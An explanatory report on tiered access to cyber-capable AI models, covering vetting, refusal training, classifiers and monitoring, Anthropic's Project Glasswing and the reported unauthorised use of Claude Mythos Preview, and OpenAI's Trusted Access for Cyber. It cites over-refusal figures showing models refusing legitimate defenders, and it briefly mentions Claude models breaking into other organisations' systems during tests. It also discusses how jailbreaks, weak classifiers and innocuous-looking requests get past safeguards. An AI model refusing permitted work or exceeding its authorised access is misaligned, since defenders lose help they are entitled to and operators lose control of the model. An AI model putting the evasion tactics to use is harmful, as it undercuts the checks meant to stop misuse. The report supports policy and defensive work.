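# Tiered access to dual-use AI models: vetting, partner products and unauthorised use

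## What tiered access is and what it is meant to prevent

Under tiered access, an AI developer gives users different models, or different safeguards on the same model, depending on how far it has vetted them. Vetting means checking, before granting access, who a user is, what work they do and how well they protect that access. Developers use tiered access for dual-use capabilities, which can serve protective or scientific work but can also be used to cause serious harm. The leading example is finding flaws in software, and another is detailed knowledge of pathogens.

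According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the large developers in that industry body mostly agree on two dangers of cyber-capable models. A model could let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or a system could run a whole attack without a human. The developers agree less on how to provide access. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, contrasts Anthropic, which has restricted access to a small group, with OpenAI, which argues for wider distribution and graduated safeguards.

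### One request from two people

An engineer at a hospital who finds a flaw in its patient-records software might ask a model whether an outsider could exploit it. She needs the answer to decide whether to take the system offline tonight or leave the fix until the weekend. Someone planning to break into the hospital would ask the same question, quite possibly in the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a shorter example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step in a repair or a break-in.

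A refusal policy based only on the text of a request gives identical requests the same answer. If an intruder and an engineer send the same request, the policy must either help both or refuse both. Interpreting the text more cleverly does not solve this, because the text does not contain the fact that distinguishes the two people.

Vetting users can make it worthwhile to answer requests that would be too risky to answer for everyone. Let p be the share of people sending a given request who would misuse the answer, B the good that an honest user gets from it, and H the harm that a misuser does with it beyond what they could have done without the model. Answering does more good than harm when (1 − p)B is greater than pH, which means when p is below B/(B + H). If misuse does a thousand times as much harm as honest use does good, answering is worthwhile only if fewer than about one sender in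 a thousand would misuse the answer. A developer who judges only the text of a request has to accept the value of p among everyone who sends it. Vetting lets the developer answer a smaller group in which p is hopefully lower, while B and H stay the same. The formula also explains why developers refuse some requests from everyone, since no realistic check makes p small enough when H is enormous.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the response to one prompt, a request for a working demonstration of an already published flaw, depends on the account's access level. An ordinary account gets a refusal or safer alternatives, while a vetted account gets the demonstration.

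There is some evidence on how often models refuse legitimate users when they judge requests by their text alone. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,390 prompts that student teams had written while defending live systems against professional attackers in a US college competition, so every prompt came from a legitimate defender. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting vague and watered-down answers as refusals. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system, which is clearly defensive work.

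Oddly, the models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they had permission, against 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote the refused prompts without that claim, the rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be luck, because they retried only refused prompts and the rate could hardly have risen. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The data also contain no attackers, so the study measures how often models refuse legitimate users but not how often they help attackers.

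It is sensible to discount a user's claim to have permission, because anyone can easily type a false one, though refusing people because they make the claim looks perverse. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) concludes that the missing information has to come from outside the conversation, through checks on the person that are hard to fake.

### The layers of control

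Checks on the user are only the outermost control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, argues for combining several controls because different methods tend to fail in different cases. A user of a tiered model meets seven controls, roughly in the order below.

Tiered access starts with vetting, which Shah and colleagues model on banks' customer checks. The developer would check government-issued ID and search terrorist lists and press reports. It would also review the applicant's past requests to AI models and require a written statement of intended use, like the protocols universities require from researchers for dual-use work. These checks cover the applicant only up to the day of approval, so they give the developer no information about how that person will later use the model or who else will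 use their access.

Contract terms set out what an approved user may do and who else they may give access to. The terms do not detect misuse, but they allow the developer to act on it as a breach of contract if it is discovered later. A company with a legal department has more reason to comply than an anonymous account holder.

Account security, such as a login that resists phishing, ties the session to the approved person. But even a perfect login establishes only who has connected. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a software agent acting on someone's behalf can have flawless credentials and still step outside its mandate immediately after the check. An approved person can also go beyond what they were approved to do once they have logged in.

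Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but these refusals can depend only on the conversation and any information the developer supplies about the account, and users can word a harmful request to look harmless. Researchers have built many prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get round this training, and Shah and colleagues doubt that training can make a model totally robust to them.

A blocking classifier is a separate automated system that scans requests or answers and stops those it flags as dangerous. Because it runs outside the model, the developer can set it differently for different accounts, which makes it well suited to tiered access. OpenAI uses classifiers this way, so its vetted defenders get fewer classifier refusals. A classifier has to run quickly to avoid keeping users waiting, so it may be less capable than the model it guards, and Wybitul notes that attackers can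 exploit this gap. A classifier that processes one exchange at a time will also miss a harmful project that someone has split into ordinary-looking questions.

Monitoring after the fact can catch such a project because it covers weeks of use and many accounts together. Banks watch for connections from sanctioned countries, sudden jumps in volume and changes in who owns an account. Shah and colleagues suggest that AI developers do the same, and also compare a user's requests with their stated purpose. But this monitoring happens late, and it needs records. Under zero data retention, the developer does not keep a customer's requests and answers after processing them, so there is little to examine. The developer's records also do not cover what a user does with an answer elsewhere.

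Suspension closes an account only after another layer of safeguards has detected misuse. It prevents the account from receiving further answers, but the user keeps any already received.

### Five routes to unauthorised use

Unauthorised use means use by someone who never received access, or use by an approved user in ways the developer did not approve. It can happen through partners, suppliers or intermediaries. A partner is an organisation that the developer has vetted and given restricted access. A supplier, which press reports often call a third-party vendor, does work for the developer. An intermediary is a company whose product, service or cloud platform stands between the developer and the end user. A partner becomes an intermediary when it builds the model into something it sells.

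| Route | Why it gets past the first checks | Layers that answer it |
|---|---|---|
| An approved user misuses access | The identity and the approval are both genuine | Blocking classifiers, for requests closed to every tier; monitoring against the stated purpose; suspension |
| An insider or supplier passes access on | The person holds legitimate access through their job | Vetting of staff and suppliers; contract terms; account security that limits each person to what the job needs; monitoring |
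| Stolen credentials | The login belongs to a real, approved account | Account security; monitoring for changes in place or volume; suspension |
| False accounts and resale | The applicant is not who they claim to be, or buys access in order to sell it | Vetting; monitoring across accounts; suspension |
| A partner's product exposes more than intended | The developer vetted the partner and not the partner's customers | Contract terms that bind the partner to its own checks; blocking classifiers on the developer's side; monitoring |

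Trained refusals hardly appear in the table, although they limit the damage on every route. But developers loosen refusals and classifiers for the accounts they trust most, so a thief with an approved defender's password gets the loosened settings. The more permissive the tier, the more it depends on account security and monitoring. Suspension also works better on some routes than on others. Someone with a false account can open another, and cutting off a partner's product takes it away from all its honest customers too.

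### Where the idea came from

Developers were holding back parts of their releases well before models could find serious software flaws. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only the smallest of its four versions because it was concerned about fake news and impersonation. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model nine months after the first, and used the time between releases to look for misuse. It also gave four research organisations early access to the models, under a legal agreement or through a secured interface. In a staged release like this one, everyone eventually gets every version, and the stages give the developer more time, though a leak can cut that time short. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*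 (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service, and that the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaked 12 days later.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed a more lasting arrangement, in which users work with the model on the developer's servers and never hold a copy. Shevlane argued that giving users enough information to make a model useful also enables them to do harm with it. Hosting the model avoids this problem because the developer can allow some uses and block others. Shevlane distinguished use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, from controls on modification and copying, which stop users from removing the use controls. Hosting also lets the developer withdraw access later by closing an account, which would not work if users had their own copies.

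The 2025 proposals put more weight on users' identity. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) described "differential access" to cyber capabilities, which meant promoting access to low-risk capabilities, managing access to riskier ones, and denying the riskiest by default to all but a few defenders. It was as concerned with defenders lacking access as with attackers gaining it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) called for know-your-customer checks, the term banks use for verifying clients. These would let virologists and others with a legitimate need use dual-use capabilities, but they would lose access if they tried to jailbreak the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would make it standard for all of the most capable systems to have hosted access, identity checks, logging and a way to revoke access.

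*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the access tiers of 2026 as a consolidation of 2019 practice. Its criticism concerns accountability: who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what someone denied access can do about it.

### Identity and intent

Wybitul makes the most detailed argument that know-your-customer checks get round the problem of the two identical requests. In his scheme, the developer sorts sensitive knowledge into categories and decides what credential each requires. In pathogen biology, basic knowledge might need no check, moderate-risk laboratory protocols an ID check costing under two dollars, and the riskiest material a biosafety certificate. As the model writes an answer, a classifier identifies the category and the system checks whether the user has the required credential. If the user doesn't, the system can refuse,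 or allow the answer and log it more closely.

Wybitul claims that this helps with both errors. He thinks it is a strict improvement for honest users who now meet refusals, because the developer need only ask for verification where it would otherwise have refused, and users who choose not to verify are no worse off. Blocking harmful requests that now slip through does burden honest users, who must verify themselves to get answers they used to get without doing so. Wybitul thinks this burden is small in biology. He estimates that even a crude system that demanded verification for every question related to pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries.

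Tiered access is not quite a "strict improvement", because it gives a group of people answers that nobody could get before, and some of them may be dishonest or careless with a password. Wybitul replies that developers can make the checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. That may be so, but the paper is a conceptual proposal and does not test it. He also concedes that nobody has validated the sorting of answers into risk categories, that linking names to requests creates a surveillance risk, and that researchers in countries without the right certificates could be shut out.

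A deeper objection is that identity does not prove intent. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), which is about permissions for AI agents, holds that intent has no ground truth to check against, because nobody can observe another person's thoughts, before or after the act. A system can estimate intent, but calling the estimate "verified" is misleading. This seems right, and it rules out the strong reading of "solve" in Wybitul's title. A virologist with a grudge would pass a passport check. OpenAI concedes something similar when it makes wider access depend on surer knowledge not only of the user's identity, which is all an ID check covers, but also of which systems the user aims the model at and whether anyone has authorised the work.

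The weaker claim still holds, and it is the one that matters for deciding whether to vet, because vetting only has to bring p below the threshold, not to zero. Vetting lowers p partly by selecting who gets access and partly by creating consequences for misuse. Wybitul sees the main purpose of a cheap ID check as deterring people and leaving a trail for investigators. If the developer also keeps comparing requests with the user's stated purpose, its estimate of the user's intent improves over time. How far p falls is an empirical question, and the case for know-your-customer checks depends on the answer more than its proponents acknowledge.

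### The open-weight limit

All of this assumes that the attacker needs the restricted model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. Someone who runs one on their own hardware faces no vetting, outside classifier or suspension, and can easily train away its refusals, as Shah and colleagues point out. Once a rival's open-weight model can do what the restricted one does, the harm that an answer adds (H in the formula above) falls towards zero, and the restriction mostly hinders honest users.

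In an early case of restricted access, OpenAI kept the larger versions of GPT-2 secret. Students in Munich and at Brown University replicated the model, and one group published its version. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer work.

In 2026, the lead that tiered access gives defenders is probably a matter of months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most cyber-capable model at the time, in April. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, put Chinese models (many of them open-weight) about seven months behind American ones and projected that adversaries could match Mythos by November 2026 or sooner. RUSI distrusts the usual estimates of the lag, but reports that some open models have come close to the frontier on cyber benchmarks, though closed models are still better at the hardest exploitation work. *Asymmetry by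 Design* adds that adversaries can also steal a model or build their own, and suggests that once open models match a capability, developers may do better to promote its use among defenders than to restrict it.

A tiered scheme gives defenders a head start, and its value depends on how fast they can use it. IAPS cites a survey of 150 respondents who run industrial control systems, in which only 15% of organisations applied patches monthly or more often, and most sectors did so quarterly or less often. A seven-month head start would give an operator that patches quarterly time for two rounds of patches.

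## Project Glasswing and the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it decided not to release to the public. The programme began on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The case is evidence of how much vetted defenders can do with a restricted model and how difficult it is to prevent unauthorised use.

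### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model. Anthropic attributes the model's skill at attacking software to its general ability to write and reason about code. According to Anthropic's programme announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

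Older models could also find flaws, but they were much worse at writing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a break-in. Anthropic's technical report on the model, the *System Card* (2026), describes a test that gave models a set of crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to turn one into a working exploit. In earlier work on the same flaws, Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview could reliably pick out the most exploitable bugs, and it built exploits from four of them, while Opus 4.6 could use only one. The test left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, so these exploits would not by themselves have taken over a real user's machine.

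Outside testers ran the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It was the first frontier model to complete one simulated attack on a corporate network, which the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model failed on another range that imitated industrial control systems. It also found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. These results suggest that in April the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help, but it was harder to judge whether it could attack well-defended ones.

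Anthropic was not obliged to hold the model back. A footnote in the system card says the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Anthropic therefore wrote Glasswing's terms itself and could change them as it liked, the kind of arrangement RUSI criticises for its lack of accountability. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* mentions a suspicion that the company's caution was partly marketing, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "fear-based marketing". The outside tests are some reason to think the warning was true, even if it also served as marketing.

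### Who got access, and on what terms

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch. They were Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access and could scan open-source software as well as their own.

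The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their own code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, secure laptops and other devices on their networks, and carry out penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits for this work. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose volunteers would have to deal with many of the reported flaws.

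Partners could access the model through Anthropic's interface or through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were therefore intermediaries as well as partners.

Anthropic monitored Glasswing partners' requests with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it works, but did not block requests that set them off. It sorted the requests the probes looked for into three categories. "Prohibited" requests, such as developing a computer worm, have almost no innocent purpose. Writing exploits was "high risk dual use", because some people have good reasons to do it but the harm could be large. Searching for vulnerabilities was ordinary "dual use", since most people who do it mean well. For models on general release, Anthropic planned to block the prohibited requests and, in many or most cases, the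 high-risk ones.

This makes sense for exploits, because defenders often write one to prove that a flaw is real. It is harder to see why Anthropic did not block the prohibited category, since by its own description blocking it would affect hardly any defenders. Without a blocking classifier, the scheme depended heavily on partner vetting and on how quickly Anthropic's staff acted on what the probes flagged. The model's trained refusals and Anthropic's usage policy still applied.

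### What the partners found

Anthropic published its first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 22 May. By then Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

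Anthropic reported that Cloudflare's team thought the model had a lower rate of false alarms than human testers. But Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that Cloudflare warned of many false positives that people had to review, especially in software written in C and C++, older languages more prone to memory errors. Both accounts can be true, because a tool that produces far more reports than a human can have a lower rate of false alarms and still leave people with more of them to review.

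The partners' total is difficult to check because Anthropic did not explain how partners had verified their findings, and it withheld most details to keep attackers from exploiting unpatched flaws. It published more about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, for which independent security firms reviewed some of the results.

| Stage of the open-source scan, by 22 May | Number of flaws |
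|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Suspected flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Those that reviewers had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among the checked ones | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Flaws that reviewers agreed were high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported high or critical flaws with a patch | 75 |

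The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it often overrated the severity. If the partners' 10,000 flaws came straight from the model and held up at the same rate, about 6,200 would really be high or critical, which is still a large number for six weeks' work. The partners may have already filtered their figures, and the correction would then be smaller.

Only 14% of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported had a known patch. Anthropic said this was partly because security researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and most of that period remained. It added that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic conceded that the low figure also reflected a real problem, because serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average and some maintainers had asked it to slow down its reports. Anthropic had yet to report a further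 827 confirmed flaws.

Companies fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. The comparison is rough because the two sets of flaws probably differ, but it suggests that the speed of repair depended more on who owned the code than on which model found the flaw.

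### The June expansion

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic announced about 150 new partner organisations in more than 15 countries. Some were in industries with little presence among the first partners, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Many supplied software that many other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

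Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it received access. Anthropic did not publish them. After the events of April, it would be useful to know whether they covered contractors as well as employees, and whether they required organisations to report a lapse within a set time.

Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without adequate safeguards. When it announced a successor, Mythos 5, Anthropic again gave Glasswing partners access first and lifted the relevant safeguards for them. The US government suspended access to that model in June.

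### The dispute over sharing findings

At first, partners could not share their findings outside the programme. The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" (non-disclosure agreement), but that partners had asked for confidentiality and the agreements they signed included it. According to Quartz (2026), partners worried about exposing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them if their involvement became known.

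These are good reasons for temporary secrecy. The 90-day convention exists because publishing a flaw before a patch is available helps attackers. Confidentiality does more damage when a flaw affects many organisations. A company can fix a flaw in its own product without telling anyone how it found it. But if its competitors have probably made the same kind of mistake, they can look for it only if someone tells them.

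Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, argued in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Some practitioners agreed. Jacob Warner, director of IT at the security firm Xcape, said in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026) that keeping findings among "an elite tier of tech firms" had created an "untenable security imbalance".

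In mid-May Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code. Computing reported that they could pass information to other companies' security teams, governments, industry bodies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, if they followed responsible disclosure practices. The Star reported that the change began in the week before 19 May, so it may have come before Gottheimer's letter. Critics were already making the argument by then, and it is hard to tell how much they influenced the decision.

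The new terms lifted a restriction on sharing but do not require partners to share, so a small hospital or water company still depends on a large company choosing to warn it. A partner may prefer to repair its product and stay quiet to protect its reputation.

### The unauthorised use that Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release and had used it regularly since. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) dates the announcement to 7 April, so the unauthorised use had gone on for two weeks before the public learned of it.

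Bloomberg relied on documentation and one person familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. According to The Next Web, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. This is fairly good evidence that the group could use the model, but the evidence about how the group behaved is weaker because it comes from an insider.

*Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, a post on the technology news forum Slashdot, reproduces a longer extract from Bloomberg's report. In this account, the group belonged to a private Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased AI models. One person in the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and had permission to use models and software for that work. According to the source, the group combined this person's access with information about Anthropic's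 systems, some of which was exposed in an earlier data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with several AI developers.

The source said that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. According to the source, the group had sent Mythos no prompts related to cybersecurity, and had asked for things like simple websites to avoid detection. The source also claimed that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models. In the extract, Bloomberg's source appears to be the contractor. If so, the source had an obvious reason to present the group as harmless, but little reason to volunteer that the group could use other models.

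On 22 April, Anthropic confirmed to PYMNTS only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning a supplier's systems (*Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*). It said it had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its suppliers or affected its own systems. CBS News received a similar statement and added that Anthropic uses a small number of such suppliers to develop its models (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). Anthropic did not confirm how widely or for how long the group had used the model, or whether it had found any vulnerabilities, as The National CIO Review pointed out (*Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System*).

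Commentators made stronger claims than either Anthropic or Bloomberg's source. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, the model had "already been breached by China". He offered no evidence, so this should count as a guess. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the contractor gave "colleagues" access to the model, whereas the extract from Bloomberg describes members of a chat channel.

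By early October 2026 Anthropic had apparently not published the outcome of its investigation. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four later, separate cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that a supplier's mistake had connected to the open internet. Those cases did not involve people using Mythos Preview without permission.

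### Which controls failed and which held

Without a published investigation, any account of the failure has to rest on Bloomberg's report and Anthropic's short statements. These suggest a problem with account security, particularly with the rule that a login should give each person only the access their job requires. The contractor may have been allowed to evaluate Mythos Preview and let others use that access. Or the contractor may have been allowed to use only other models, and the systems may have failed to keep Mythos Preview separate. The claim that the group could reach several unreleased models fits the second possibility slightly better, but an evaluator might well have legitimate access to several.

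Even perfect vetting of the 50 Glasswing partners would not have kept the group out, because it got in through a company that worked for Anthropic and was not a partner in the programme. The Next Web describes the case as a supplier's security failure as much as a failure to govern the model. That seems fair, though Anthropic chose the supplier and decided what its staff could reach.

Monitoring does not seem to have caught the group either. In its first public statements, Anthropic referred to a report of unauthorised access, and nothing it has published suggests that it knew earlier. The group may have gone undetected because it asked for things like a simple website, which did not resemble the worms, exploits and vulnerability research that Anthropic's probes were meant to detect.

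Shah and colleagues suggest comparing users' requests with their stated purposes. If Anthropic did this, a bank that joined Glasswing to secure its payment systems and then started building hobby websites would stand out. An evaluator doing the same would not, because evaluators try models on all sorts of ordinary tasks. This made unauthorised use easier to hide in the supplier's environment, whether or not the group realised it.

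If the group really did avoid cybersecurity, the incident did not test trained refusals or blocking classifiers. It is also unclear which safeguards were running. Anthropic had turned off classifier blocking for partners, and it said in its September report that running cybersecurity evaluations without the usual cyber safeguards was standard practice. A supplier that tests models may therefore have more permissive access than many customers. If the group had wanted to look for flaws in other people's software, there may have been little to stop it except someone reading an alert in time.

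Anthropic found no sign that the activity had spread to its own systems, so the separation between the supplier and the company seems to have worked. The model's weights also seem to have stayed secure, since nobody has claimed that the group obtained them. The word "leaked" in Quiroz-Gutierrez's title is therefore misleading. The group used the model on servers it did not control, and Anthropic could still cut off its access, which is the advantage of hosting that Shevlane described.

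Anthropic was slow to use that advantage. The group still had access when Bloomberg published, and Anthropic has not announced when it ended.

### What could have shortened the access

The most promising measure would have been to check who was using the model, because this would work even against users who avoided suspicious requests. In April only about 50 organisations were supposed to have Mythos Preview, along with Anthropic's staff and some testers. With a list that short, a developer can approve each account by name for each model, refuse all others by default, and check daily for sessions from an unfamiliar person, device or place. These checks would fail if the contractor was on the list and the others used the same login, so the developer would also have to make logins hard to share, for example by requiring a physical security key.

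Expiry dates on access would also help. A supplier's staff need a model only while they are evaluating it, and if permission ends with each assignment, a forgotten or overly broad permission does less damage. The breach at Mercor was another opportunity to reduce the risk, because once information about a developer's systems has leaked from one company, the developer has to assume that strangers have it and check what they could do with it. Anthropic may already have done some of this, but the public record does not cover its internal measures.

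The person who told Bloomberg about the access feared reprisal. A developer could encourage reporting, at little expense, by promising lenient treatment to people who quickly disclose a lapse, including those who took part in it. Software companies similarly pay researchers who report flaws. Some members of a group driven by curiosity might have accepted such an offer, but people who intended to use the model for crime would not, so it could only supplement the technical measures.

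### False comfort or a head start

Lindner thought a leak was "bound to happen". By his count, about 40 companies had the model, which probably meant thousands of people, and each new organisation raised the chance that someone unsuitable would get in. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has a 1% chance each month of letting in an outsider. The chance of at least one lapse in a month is then about 40% with 50 organisations (1 − 0.99^50) and about 87% with 200, roughly the size of Glasswing after June. This treats lapses as independent, and a real figure could be much lower, but a developer that keeps adding partners should plan for lapses and concentrate on finding them quickly.

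The April episode is weak support for Lindner's particular argument, however, because the weak point was a supplier, and having fewer partners would not have fixed that. If anything, the lesson is more worrying than Lindner's, since a developer can publish a careful list of partners while people who are not on it also have access.

The argument for limiting the model to a few organisations is that it gave them time to repair flaws before attackers could use it to find them. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos* that if anyone with a credit card could use the model, attackers would have previously unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software. The organisations' work also protected outsiders, because everyone who updates Firefox gets Mozilla's 271 repairs. In May, Anthropic cited some wider signs of progress, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with over five times the usual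 number of patches.

The Next Web judged that the unauthorised access undermined the logic of a head start "without entirely defeating it", which seems about right. If the group's account is true, a few curious people used the model to build websites, while organisations responsible for much of the world's software used it to repair that software. Restricting access works by keeping the number of capable attackers low for a while, and it can still work after a few failures. But a single determined criminal or intelligence service with the same access could have done far more harm than the Discord group, and Anthropic's monitoring might have taken just as long to notice a careful one.

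The stronger criticism is that the time helped some defenders much more than others. It helped most where one organisation owned the code, belonged to the programme and could push a repair out to its users. It helped much less with open-source software, where 75 of 530 reported flaws had a known patch by late May, and with operators who install updates only every few months. Outsiders without access to the model also depended on partners for warnings, which the original confidentiality terms made harder to give. Finding flaws faster than anyone can repair them also creates a risk, because a growing list of unpatched flaws is valuable to anyone who steals it.

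Even so, releasing the model to everyone in April would have left maintainers with the same backlog and given attackers the same tool. The better alternative to a small group of users was a larger one with good checks, which is closer to what OpenAI did with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Anthropic came to accept much of this. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities, too many for a hand-picked list. On 6 October it announced that Glasswing's members would move into the Specialized Access tier of its expanded Cyber Verification Program, to which security teams can apply.

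## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted security workers models that refuse fewer of their requests. It began as a pilot in February 2026, two months before Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and OpenAI now calls it Daybreak Access. Anthropic chose Glasswing's first members itself, while OpenAI takes applications, including from individuals.

### From a pilot to two tiers

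OpenAI launched the pilot with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards. The rating was a precaution, since OpenAI said publicly that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). But the safeguards hindered legitimate work. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Cyber Safety*, the company could reroute suspicious-looking requests to GPT-5.2, an older model. Users with trusted access could keep using GPT-5.3-Codex, and teams that needed fewer restrictions could ask to join an invitation-only scheme.

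OpenAI widened the programme on 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was scaling up to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.4 further trained to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Individuals could apply through ChatGPT and companies through OpenAI's sales staff, according to TestingCatalog, a news site about AI products. At first, only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber.

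GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. To show what the model added, OpenAI compared how it and GPT-5.5 with trusted access responded to a request to run a published exploit against a live server. GPT-5.5 offered a safer way to check for the flaw, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tried it on a test machine.

In August OpenAI reorganised all this into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and released GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) links the change to the high refusal rates many defenders had faced with several developers' models. OpenAI released its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September and a security version of it, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November.

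### Who can apply and what they get

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) defines the two tiers, and the company's help pages add the conditions. After the November release, the arrangements were roughly these:

| | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | Anyone | Individuals, companies and governments that apply and win approval | Individuals and organisations with a separate approval for advanced work |
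| Checks | No cyber vetting | Identity verification, legal statements, account security and monitoring | The same; for GPT-6 Cyber, API requests must also come from approved networks by default |
| Models | Public models with full safeguards | General models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards set for defensive work | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers first |
| What opens up | General coding and safer kinds of security help | Finding flaws, code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Testing exploits, advanced vulnerability research, penetration testing |
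| What stays closed | Many requests for working exploits | Most highly dual-use requests, such as attacking a live production system to test it | Work on systems the user has no permission to test; help that could severely harm essential services |

Individuals must protect their accounts with a hardware security key, a small device needed at login. A company applies through one of its administrators, and one approval covers both the API (the interface a company's own software uses to call a model) and OpenAI's apps. Applicants may have to describe their organisation's security skills, the work they want to do and the workspace they will use. OpenAI reviews each request, and approval is not automatic. OpenAI says only a company's administrators can change the Daybreak settings on an API project, which should stop access from spreading to every developer who wants it.

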